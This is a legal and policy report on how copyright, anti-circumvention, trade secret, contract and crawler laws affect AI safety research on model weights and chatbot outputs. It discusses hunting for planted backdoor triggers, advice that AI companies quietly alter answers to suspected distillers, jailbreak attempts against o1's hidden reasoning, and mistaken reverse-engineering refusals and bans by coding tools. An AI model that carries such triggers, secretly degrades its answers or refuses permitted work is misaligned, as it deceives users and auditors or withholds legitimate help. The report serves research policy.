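The researcher in INTERNALS wants to decrypt a file, and the statute lists decryption as an example of circumvention. She has permission to run the app on her phone, but courts have not treated buying a DVD as permission to break its encryption, and a company would argue the same about its app. If the developer owned the model and had authorized her research through a safe harbor like HackerOne's, she would have the copyright owner's authority and would not be circumventing anything, but in this example nobody has authorized her research.

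Her first possible defense is that the weights aren't a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative AI models. People choose the training data and the design, but an automated process sets the weights, and American copyright requires a human author. Relying on this argument would be risky, partly because the same encryption may also protect ordinary program code, which copyright does cover.

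The exemption for encryption research doesn't fit, because she wants to study the model, not the encryption. The two security exemptions are more promising. Her phone is a lawfully acquired device and she owns it, so she meets the access condition. The researcher in AUDIT would fail it, because a chatbot's servers belong to someone else.

Whether she qualifies then depends on what she is looking for. If she is looking for a hidden trigger that she suspects someone planted to make the model ignore its safeguards, the three-year exemption probably covers her, provided she takes care to avoid harm and uses what she learns for safety. Such a trigger is a security flaw by any normal definition. If she wants to find out which activations appear when the model lies, the exemption probably doesn't cover her. The word "solely" in the exemption makes it risky to combine the two projects.

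In 2024, NTIA proposed a way around this by asking the Register to read "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption broadly enough to include at least some biased, discriminatory or infringing outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office declined. One reason was procedural, since nobody had asked to expand that exemption. Another was that the reading wouldn't help people testing chatbots on companies' servers, which they neither owned nor had permission to test. The second reason doesn't apply to a phone, so INTERNALS would be a much better case for asking again.

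Even the security exemption covers only "computer programs". American law defines a program as a set of statements or instructions used directly or indirectly in a computer to bring about a certain result. Weights help bring about a result, but they look more like data that a program reads. If a court held that they were another kind of copyrighted work, the ban would apply and the exemption might not.

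If she gets past section 1201 lawfully, ordinary copyright is a smaller obstacle. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that copying a program to study it is fair use if the person has a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. But the app's license may forbid reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced such a term even though copyright law alone might have allowed the reverse engineering.

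A researcher can avoid the digital lock by choosing a model with unencrypted weights, such as Llama or one of the models in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. Section 1201 doesn't restrict reading a file that has no access control, although the model's license still applies. This helps if she wants to know how language models work in general, but not if she wants to study a particular company's app.

### Europe's right to study a program

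Article 5(3) of the EU's 2009 Software Directive allows anyone entitled to use a copy of a program to "observe, study or test" how it functions, in order to determine the ideas and principles behind it. They may do so only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are already entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that removes this right. The United Kingdom has kept equivalent rules since leaving the EU.

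The EU's Court of Justice applied the right generously in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming had bought a license for a learning edition of SAS's statistical software and studied the software to write a competing product. The license limited the purposes for which the company could use the software, but the Court held that those limits could not stop it from observing, studying and testing the program, as long as it didn't infringe SAS's exclusive rights.

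Article 5(3) suits interpretability better than anything in section 1201. It permits a researcher to discover the principles behind a system's behavior, which is what interpretability aims to do. She doesn't need to be looking for a security flaw or have any qualifications.

The encryption makes her position less certain. Article 5(3) covers what she learns while running the program, but a company could argue that the app loads the model for her without entitling her to a readable copy. Decompilation, which means translating a program's code back into something a person can read, is subject to stricter rules that allow it mainly for making other software compatible.

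She has two good answers. The software directive's provision on locks is aimed at people who distribute tools for removing them or hold such tools for commercial purposes, and doesn't mention someone who gets past a lock for her own study. She also has fairly direct support, though only from a recital, in the EU's general copyright directive of 2001, under which the protection of locks should not prevent circumvention needed for acts that Article 5(3) of the software directive permits.

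All of this assumes that weights are part of a computer program, a term that the Software Directive doesn't define. They arguably are, because the app's code can't produce a sensible sentence without them and they determine what the computer does with each input. In *Emotional Perception*, a 2024 patent case, the English Court of Appeal treated the weights of a neural network as a computer program for similar reasons. But patent law has different aims, and the ruling doesn't decide the copyright question.

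The EU's Court of Justice has taken a narrower view of what copyright in software protects, focusing on source code and object code, the versions of a program that people write and machines run. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), it held that the directive didn't protect the changing values that a video game stored in memory while it ran, because nobody could use them to reproduce the program. Unlike those values, weights stay the same from one use to the next, but a developer's rival could argue that they too are only numbers that a program uses.

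In Europe, a researcher could be worse off if weights have no copyright protection. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that the user rights in the EU's database directive didn't apply to a database that the directive left unprotected, so its owner could restrict users by contract. A court that reasoned the same way about software would find that Article 8 of the software directive doesn't void an app's ban on studying its unprotected weights.

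| If weights are | US ban on breaking the lock | US three-year security exemption | EU right to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a computer program | Applies | Available for security research | Applies despite the contract |
| Another kind of copyrighted work | Applies | Probably unavailable | Probably doesn't apply |
| Not protected by copyright | Doesn't apply unless the lock also guards protected code | Not needed for the weights | Probably doesn't apply, so a contract could forbid study |

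The first row describes the best outcome in Europe for the researcher in INTERNALS. In the United States, she would prefer the outcome in the last row, unless her project concerns security.

### Trade secrets

A company can also protect weights as a trade secret, whether or not copyright covers them. It must show that the weights are secret, that they have commercial value because they are secret, and that it took reasonable steps to protect them. Encryption is good evidence of such steps. Secrecy is harder to show for a file on millions of phones than for one kept on the company's own servers, but a file that nobody can read may still be secret.

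Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. The EU's trade secrets directive of the same year allows a person to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. Neither rule requires the person to hold an academic post or have a security purpose.

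But the European rule applies only if the researcher is free from any "legally valid duty" to limit what she acquires. An app's license could create that duty by forbidding reverse engineering. If the weights are part of a program, Article 8 of the Software Directive voids the license term to the extent that it forbids the study that Article 5(3) allows, which also removes the duty. Otherwise the term may be valid, and breaking it could expose her to a trade secret claim as well as a contract claim.

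In the United States, it is unclear whether reverse engineering is still a proper way to acquire a trade secret if a researcher violated section 1201 to do it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists reverse engineering alongside "any other lawful means", which suggests that Congress had lawful reverse engineering in mind. A company could plausibly argue that illegal decryption doesn't qualify, though the researcher could answer that section 1201 has its own penalties.

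Her legal risk also depends on what she publishes. A paper on how the model represents deception needn't disclose the weights, and it would be hard to show that it gave a competitor much of commercial value. If she posted the decrypted file, the company could say that she had destroyed its trade secret, and perhaps infringed its copyright too. European law exempts someone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The American protection is narrower, covering only someone who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. A researcher who finds dangerous but lawful behavior in a model might therefore be able to publish the secret details in Europe, if a court regards the company's conduct as wrongdoing. The American protection would not cover her even if she reported them in confidence.

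## Who may copy model outputs in bulk for research?

The nonprofit in OUTPUTS asks chatbots questions, saves 200,000 answers and publishes them. It does not need to bypass any technical protection to do this. Copyright is a limited obstacle, because in most countries nobody owns the copyright in text that no human wrote. The research exceptions matter mainly for passages that a model repeats from someone's book or article, and they permit copying more readily than publishing. For everything else, the obstacle is the contract the nonprofit accepted when it opened its accounts.

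### Does anyone own a chatbot's answer?

The human-author requirement that makes copyright in model weights doubtful in the United States also applies to model outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an attempt to register a picture with an AI system as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that if AI companies could claim copyright in their models' answers, they would gain a new right to control how other people use text the companies did not write.

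The dataset can still contain human writing. The nonprofit wrote its own prompts, but a collection like ShareChat includes messages from thousands of strangers, and copyright can protect a long, inventive message like any other text. Models also repeat passages from their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs, whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible for those answers, not the people who typed the prompts. That wouldn't protect a nonprofit that put the lyrics in a public dataset, because publishing them would be the nonprofit's own act.

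In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a text that a computer generates without a human author still has an author in law, and protection lasts 50 years. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". It is unclear whether that person is the company, which built the model, or the user, who decided what to ask. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), a case about an arcade pool game, the High Court treated the programmer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. This helps the company a little, although a chatbot's user has far more freedom than the player of a pool game. Courts also require a work to be original, which they now take to mean that it reflects its author's own creative choices, and a text with no human author may fail that test.

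Ownership of outputs may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's terms have long assigned to the user whatever rights the company has in an answer, "if any". In a March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the British government also proposed removing the protection for computer-generated works under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. That would take an Act of Parliament, and section 9(3) still appeared to be in force in early December.

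Copyright in the EU protects only an author's own intellectual creation, so a chatbot's original answers are probably free to copy in the EU too. A separate EU right protects databases whose makers spent money obtaining or checking the contents. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating the contents does not count, and a chatbot company creates its answers.

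### Whom the research exceptions admit

The exceptions matter when the dataset contains something somebody owns, such as the lyrics in the Munich case. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.

Article 3 of the directive lets research organizations, libraries, museums and similar institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. A research organization is a university, a research institute or any other body "the primary goal of which is to conduct scientific research", or to teach and also do research. It must operate on a nonprofit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. A company with decisive influence over the organization may not get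 preferential access to its results. The organization may keep its copies in secure storage for research, including verifying results.

Article 4 covers mining by anyone for any purpose, unless the rights holder has reserved the right to mine the work. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. If a newspaper makes such a reservation on its site and a chatbot later repeats one of its paragraphs, the nonprofit receives the paragraph without the notice. It is unsettled whether the reservation still applies.

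Section 60d of Germany's Copyright Act goes further than the directive requires by extending the research exception to individual researchers who pursue no commercial purpose. An unaffiliated researcher like the one in AUDIT could therefore mine texts in Germany on nearly the same terms as a university.

Section 29A of the British Act lets anyone with lawful access to a work, whatever their affiliation, copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Because the test is the purpose of the copying, a university that did the work for a paying company could fail it. The 2026 government report dropped an earlier preference for a broader exception with an opt-out, so section 29A remains the main British rule on text and data mining.

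American law relies on fair use, which anyone can claim. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the person took, and the effect on its market. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable and show short snippets. A nonprofit can use that ruling to defend collecting and analyzing a chatbot's answers. It is less useful for defending a published dataset that includes a whole song or article the chatbot repeated, because readers could use the dataset in place of the original.

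In the United States, one of the three-year exemptions from section 1201 lets researchers break the digital locks on e-books and films for text and data mining, but only if they are affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education. The nonprofit in OUTPUTS wouldn't qualify because it isn't a university, but it doesn't need the exemption because it logs in with its own password.

| Rule | Who may use it | For what purpose | Does it override contracts? | May others get the copies? |
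|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organizations, libraries, museums and similar bodies | Scientific research | Yes | Not covered |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, unless the owner has opted out | Any | No | Not covered |
| Germany, section 60d | As Article 3, plus non-commercial individual researchers | Scientific research | Yes | Research partners and reviewers, if the work is non-commercial |
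| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research only | Yes | Only with the owner's permission |
| US, fair use | Anyone | Any, though purpose affects the result | No | Depends on the same four factors |
| US, mining exemption from section 1201 | Researchers at nonprofit universities | Scholarly research and teaching | No | Researchers at other such universities |

The last column shows the difficulty for OUTPUTS. Lawmakers wrote the European rules for researchers who copy texts, analyze them and publish their findings, but in OUTPUTS the texts themselves are the product.

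### Is building a dataset research?

The best test so far of how the law treats a nonprofit that publishes data is a German case. LAION, an association in Hamburg, built a freely available dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). Its software downloaded pictures to check that each one matched its description. A stock photographer, Robert Kneschke, found his work among them and sued. According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION argued that its copy was temporary, that the mining rules allowed it, and that the photographer had implicitly consented. Two Hamburg courts have accepted the mining argument.

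The regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 on the research exception alone. Kneschke objected that assembling raw material isn't the same as discovering anything. The court answered that research includes steps that lead to knowledge only later, and that LAION had published the dataset free of charge for researchers to use. Companies could use the data too, but the court held that this made no difference. Kneschke also pointed to LAION's links with a commercial AI developer, but he couldn't show that the developer had decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results.

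The Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association whose purpose is AI research. The appeal judges went significantly further than the lower court by also accepting the general exception that is open to everyone, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke had relied on a reservation of rights written in plain language, which the headline of heise online's *AI Training* describes as "not sufficient", at least with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copies.

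Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026, as the news agency report *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) announced, and Zeitgeistish gives 17 December as the date for the ruling. Until then, the appeal judgment is encouraging for the nonprofit in OUTPUTS because under it, an organization doesn't have to be a university, and a dataset can count as research even if someone else does the analysis.

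The LAION case is less encouraging about publication. LAION's dataset contained descriptions of pictures and links to them, but not the pictures themselves, so anyone who wanted Kneschke's photograph still had to fetch it from the web. A file of chatbot answers contains the text itself, including any memorized lyrics. A nonprofit publishing such a file can't replace the answers with links because they exist nowhere else.

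### When the obstacle is a contract

A copyright exception protects only against copyright claims. If the nonprofit agreed not to collect answers automatically, as users do under OpenAI's education terms, the company can sue for breach of contract even if it doesn't own the text. Companies commonly also forbid users to develop competing models with the outputs.

The nonprofit trains no models, so the ban on competing models may not affect it. But the people who download its dataset never accepted the company's terms. The nonprofit could repeat the ban in its own license, as the French government does for the proprietary models in compar:IA. A licensor who owns the copyright can sue anyone who exceeds the license's permission. When nobody owns the text, the license binds only the people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who gets the file from a colleague.

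US law sometimes sets such contracts aside because the Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California dismissed X's suit against a company that scraped public posts and sold the data. X's users own their posts, and X has only a license to display them. The judge held that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system" by suing over the copying and selling. He rejected X's separate claims about access to its servers because X hadn't plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed them.

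Other courts have disagreed about similar contract claims. A federal appeals court in New York rejected one in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), where a website objected to the copying of song lyrics it had transcribed but didn't own. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), however, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone directory, even though phone listings have no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where the Bright Data case was decided, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

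If a California court followed the Bright Data reasoning, it would probably treat the terms in OUTPUTS differently depending on what they restrict. A ban on publishing the answers gives the company control like a copyright holder's, though it has no copyright in them. Copyright law is less likely to preempt a ban on running scripts against a website, because that ban governs how people use a service, which copyright doesn't cover. The nonprofit would then be at greater risk for how it collected the answers than for posting them. Bright Data also involved public posts on X, whereas a chatbot writes its answers for someone who has logged in and accepted the terms.

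The absence of copyright can make the nonprofit's position worse. Preemption applies to "works of authorship", and a company could argue that a text without an author isn't one, so the contract still applies. A similar problem exists in Europe. Article 7 of the 2019 directive voids contract terms that conflict with the research exception in Article 3, but not terms that conflict with Article 4. Under the reasoning of *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, however, Article 7 may not help someone who copies an unprotected text, because she needs no exception to copy it. The nonprofit could invoke Article 7 for a newspaper paragraph that the chatbot repeated, but perhaps not for the chatbot's own words next to it.

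Britain's unusual rule could reverse this. If section 9(3) makes the answers copyright works and the company keeps the copyright, section 29A voids any contract term that would stop the nonprofit from copying them for non-commercial analysis. Abolishing the protection, as the government proposes, would then strengthen the company's contract. But this argument fails if the company has assigned its rights to the user, because the nonprofit would own the answers it copies and wouldn't need section 29A.

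### Why companies forbid mass copying

Companies have a commercial reason for these terms, and since 2026 the US government has also treated distillation as a security matter. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Sokhansanj explains that, originally, a small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigned to each possible output. Developers now also use the term for collecting a strong model's answers, and where possible its written reasoning, as training material.

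Distillation is common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. American companies object most to its scale in China. According to Sokhansanj, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

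The nonprofit's 200,000 answers would exceed DeepSeek's total. A company can't tell from the number alone whether someone is collecting answers for research or to train a competitor's model, and it has reason to assume the latter.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The agencies allege that the companies did this through a gray market of proxy services and shared premium subscriptions. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China dismissed the claims.

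The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", but their advice to AI companies could easily affect researchers. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, and for unusual prompts. They want companies to share their findings with each other. A nonprofit that opens several accounts and runs them day and night would match much of this profile, and other companies might hear about it.

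The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. This spoils a competitor's training data, but it would also spoil the experiment of a researcher whom the company mistook for a competitor. She might never find out, whereas she would notice if the company closed her account. If a chatbot gave the nonprofit slightly worse answers than it gives the public, the published dataset would misrepresent the answers the public gets. The nonprofit could check for this by having volunteers ask a sample of the same questions from ordinary accounts.

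Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is theft. Someone who only reads answers doesn't obtain the model's code or weights, and a trade secret claim is hard to make about information that any customer can request. He would rather see governments act against false identities and attempts to get around a ban, where hacking law may apply. He also questions how much distillation contributes, since DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models but Anthropic attributed the fewest exchanges to it. The advisory, by contrast, calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The nonprofit would fare well under a policy aimed at fraud if it registered under its own name and stopped when a company told it to.

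Congress is considering a broader measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would let the government identify, publicize and sanction foreign entities involved in "model extraction attacks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects that the bill's definition of these attacks relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which private companies write and frequently change. She wants Congress to make the definition require both account fraud and systematic extraction, and to add safe harbors for academic research and security testing. Her publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, has also warned that measures against distillation could "inadvertently criminalize standard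 academic benchmarking".

Supporters of the bill answer that it already protects research. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says it separates attacks from distillation "conducted with the model owner's approval". That helps a company's partners but not independent researchers, who don't have the owner's approval. The bill is about foreign entities, so an American nonprofit should fall outside it. This is a little less certain for a German nonprofit, although the bill's supporters clearly have China in mind.

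### New York's bill against stealth crawlers

To remove memorized newspaper text from its dataset, the nonprofit would have to compare the answers with the newspapers, probably by collecting articles automatically. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), which the state legislature passed in June, would require software that accesses a covered news site to state its identity, the company behind it, and every purpose for which someone could use the content. The bill covers sites that do the work of journalism, spend substantially on original content, publish at least monthly, and have at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. A chatbot probably isn't a covered site, so the bill wouldn't stop anyone from collecting its answers.

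If a crawler fails to disclose these things, the bill forbids deploying it in a way that would damage or burden a news site "or otherwise cause a news source economic harm". Penalties run up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Before filing a lawsuit, publishers could also get subpoenas requiring internet providers to identify an alleged violator. The text has no exemption for research, and Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, note that it has no express exemption for nonprofits either. Because the definition of a crawler includes AI agents, a researcher who tests how an agent reads the news could be an operator.

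Publishers say they need the law because hidden crawlers burden their sites. The News/Media Alliance, the trade group that backed the bill, says in *First in the Nation Legislation* that millions of bot visits a day often overwhelm local papers and broadcasters.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a group of 18 civil society organizations in a letter asking Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. They argue that anonymous crawling serves journalism, academic research and security. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to find out whether Amazon favored its own brands in search results. If the crawlers had announced their purpose, Amazon could have shown them different results. Chatbot companies could likewise change what their chatbots show to auditors who identify themselves.

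The example supports the principle better than it supports a veto, since Amazon isn't a news site and the New York bill wouldn't have affected The Markup's project. The Internet Archive (2026) objects to the bill's narrow scope, noting that it would do nothing for Wikipedia, which aggressive crawlers also burden. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that the bill's definitions are vague. A particular problem for dataset publishers is that they can't list every use that strangers might make of their data.

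A slow crawler that burdens nobody might still be lawful without disclosure, because the prohibition requires some harm. But courts may not require proof that anyone was injured under the bill, which doesn't define economic harm. A newspaper could argue that a study showing how much of its work a chatbot repeats caused it to lose subscribers.

Whether Hochul had signed the crawler bill was unconfirmed in early December. It was still awaiting her signature on 13 October, according to Martinez and colleagues. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a November batch. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. The crawler bill would take effect 90 days after being signed. EFF expects other states to follow New York, and a broader federal bill, H.R. 9915, has been before the House since July.

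### OUTPUTS in each jurisdiction

Suppose the nonprofit's main activity is research, it sells nothing, and it collected all the answers itself.

| | Saving the answers | Publishing original answers | Publishing passages the model repeated | The company's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful under copyright; fair use probably covers repeated passages | Lawful under copyright | Short ones are probably fair use; whole songs or articles are risky | A ban on scripts probably holds; a ban on publishing may not |
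| Germany | Lawful under the research exception, if the LAION judgment stands | Lawful under copyright | Only to research partners and reviewers, apart from short quotations | Probably hold for text that nobody owns |
| Rest of the EU | Lawful for a research organization; others need Article 4 | Lawful under copyright | Needs permission, apart from short quotations | As in Germany |
| United Kingdom | Lawful for non-commercial research | Probably lawful if the company assigned its rights | Needs permission, apart from short quotations | Depends on who owns the answers |

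Copyright therefore doesn't prevent the nonprofit from putting most of the dataset online in any of these places. The nonprofit should search the answers for long passages that match published works and remove them from the public file. In Germany it could keep those passages in a closed archive for named research partners and for reviewers checking its work, but it would have to end their access once the joint research or review was over. Withholding the passages from the public would most affect a study of memorization, because they are the evidence for its findings.

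The nonprofit's contract risk depends mainly on how it collects the answers. OpenAI's business terms allow extraction through the API, so collecting them there would not breach a ban on scripts. Collecting them from the website with a script would breach such a ban and would also be slow. At Wang and colleagues' pace, one account would need about five and a half months to collect 200,000 answers. Adding accounts would speed this up but is likely to attract the scrutiny that the security agencies recommend. The API is lawful and faster, but it has a scientific drawback because its answers may not be the ones the public gets.

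## How much safety research has been deterred?

Evidence about deterred research is thin because research that people give up or weaken for fear of a penalty leaves few traces. If the nonprofit in OUTPUTS decides that the website is too risky and collects its answers through the API instead, it still publishes a dataset, and nobody who downloads it would know that the nonprofit had planned a better one.

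The available evidence shows that some researchers are afraid and that AI companies have penalized people who exposed faults in their products, but it is not enough to show how much research the public has lost. Most of the people in the best-documented cases carried on and published. The evidence about people who held back comes mainly from researchers who were asking for legal protection at the time.

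### Lawsuits and prosecutions

As of early December 2026, one web search on lawsuits and threats and one news search on account bans found no lawsuit or criminal charge against an AI safety researcher over good-faith testing. Neither search covered court records or prosecutions, so they can't rule out such a case. A lawsuit against a well-known researcher would probably have made the news, but one that settled quickly might not have.

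Longpre and colleagues write that the legal risks "are not theoretical", but most of their evidence comes from computer security, where companies have used the CFAA against researchers. Security researchers still face criminal investigations, such as the Latvian proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš. The paper's example from generative AI is OpenAI's accusation in 2024 that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT.

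The Times had prompted ChatGPT until it repeated passages from the newspaper's articles, and used the results as evidence in a copyright suit. Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI tried to get the suit dismissed on the ground that this research was hacking, which overstates the importance of the accusation. OpenAI's motion relied on other legal arguments, and in April 2025 the judge let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead.

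The Times differs from an independent safety researcher because it was a plaintiff with a large legal budget. But an academic measuring how much text a model has memorized would use much the same method, and her results could help the next plaintiff. Running a model at home doesn't entirely avoid this problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, the license for Meta's Llama 2 ends a user's access if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation.

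### Letters from lawyers

Companies can frighten researchers without suing them. In February 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported on Yannick Dixken, a security engineer who found that a diving insurer's member portal exposed children's personal data. Lawyers wrote to him that his actions "likely constitute a criminal offence under Maltese law" and gave him until the end of the same day to sign a confidentiality clause. He refused and published his account.

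Dixken had found an ordinary security hole unrelated to AI, but his case is relevant here because of the clause. If he had signed, the public would probably never have heard about the letter. Known cases of legal threats therefore disproportionately involve people who resisted, and no search would find an AI researcher who gave in to such a letter.

In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas, which demand documents or testimony, to several AI safety nonprofits that had criticized it but weren't testing anything. One of them, Encode, accused the company of intimidation, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it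 suspicious that several organizations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued.

A year later, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

Neither episode counts as deterred independent research, because Encode was doing advocacy and the three researchers were employees. Outsiders may still infer from both how OpenAI treats its critics.

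### Closed accounts

Most of the recorded AI cases involve the loss of accounts. In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of frames from popular films. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, he said that one set of images had taken only 15 minutes. Marcus wrote in *An artist fights back and Midjourney* that the company revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day. Southen opened new accounts and lost those too. He and Marcus later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that he had been banned three times.

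Southen and Marcus say that Midjourney banned them for investigating its training material. Longpre and colleagues report that the company gave no warning or justification, so it is unclear which rule it thought Southen had broken. They add that suspensions without refunds quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to sign up again. Southen co-wrote Longpre and colleagues' paper, so its account of his case is well informed but not independent.

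Tim Boucher lost his Midjourney account after revealing that the service could generate nude images. He told the Daily Dot that he had found the exploit by accident while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort", and that the company deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about it appeared. Boucher, who lives in Canada, asked for a refund and his images. He also cited Canadian privacy law to demand his data and the reason for the ban. Data protection law mostly creates work for auditors, but here it gave one a way to demand an explanation. Midjourney had not replied when The Debrief published *Whistleblower who exposed Midjourney's nude image generation banned from platform*.

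OpenAI sent warnings to some users in September 2024, after it released o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before answering but shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Some users tried to make the model reveal the rest. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* describes emails in which OpenAI said it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Some recipients thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, while others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to jailbreak the model, also got the email.

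OpenAI gave a safety reason and a commercial reason for hiding the model's reasoning. It wanted its own developers to see the model's raw thoughts, which it would have had to filter before showing them to the public. It also wanted to keep a competitive advantage, which is a reason to withhold the reasoning from researchers as well as rivals.

OpenAI had outsiders red team o1, but it chose them itself. About six months before the warnings, it had also extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". OpenAI still warned Figueroa, perhaps because a legal safe harbor doesn't cover account bans, or because Mozilla isn't a university.

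The newest cases involve people who used AI as a tool rather than testing it. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts as @log4j, citing "cyber abuse". He said he had only been using its service to reverse engineer his own Samsung television. According to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026), he had published the work two days earlier, and the closure lost him about $500 in credit. On 3 November OpenAI restored his access and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had already said that Codex, the company's coding agent, never prohibited reverse engineering and that most such blocks were accidents.

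VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of Codex bans to 12 October. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans. Some people who study what data their gadgets send to the manufacturer have switched to running open-weight models on their own computers.

The researcher in INTERNALS might well want a coding agent's help to take apart the phone app, and she could lose an account over a file that is already on her phone. If she switched to a local model, her research would continue, perhaps more slowly, and nobody would record a loss. @log4j got his account back after 11 days, but he is well known and his ban caused an outcry online. A beginner would probably have more trouble getting the company's attention.

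### Work dropped or softened

At the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing in April 2024, Shayne Longpre gave the most specific public account of researchers holding back. He said he and others in his lab at MIT had been thinking about projects to test the trustworthiness of OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied. They had "lingering concerns" about liability for the testing, and for opening another account if OpenAI suspended the first.

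Longpre didn't say that the lab had dropped the work. Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, news and video game groups that opposed the exemption, said he thought he had heard that a project "was discontinued". This version suited his argument that if terms of service were stopping projects, a copyright exemption couldn't help them. Longpre answered him later in the hearing and defended the researchers' open letter, but didn't say what had happened to the project. Longpre's testimony is therefore good evidence of worry, but it does not establish that anyone abandoned a study.

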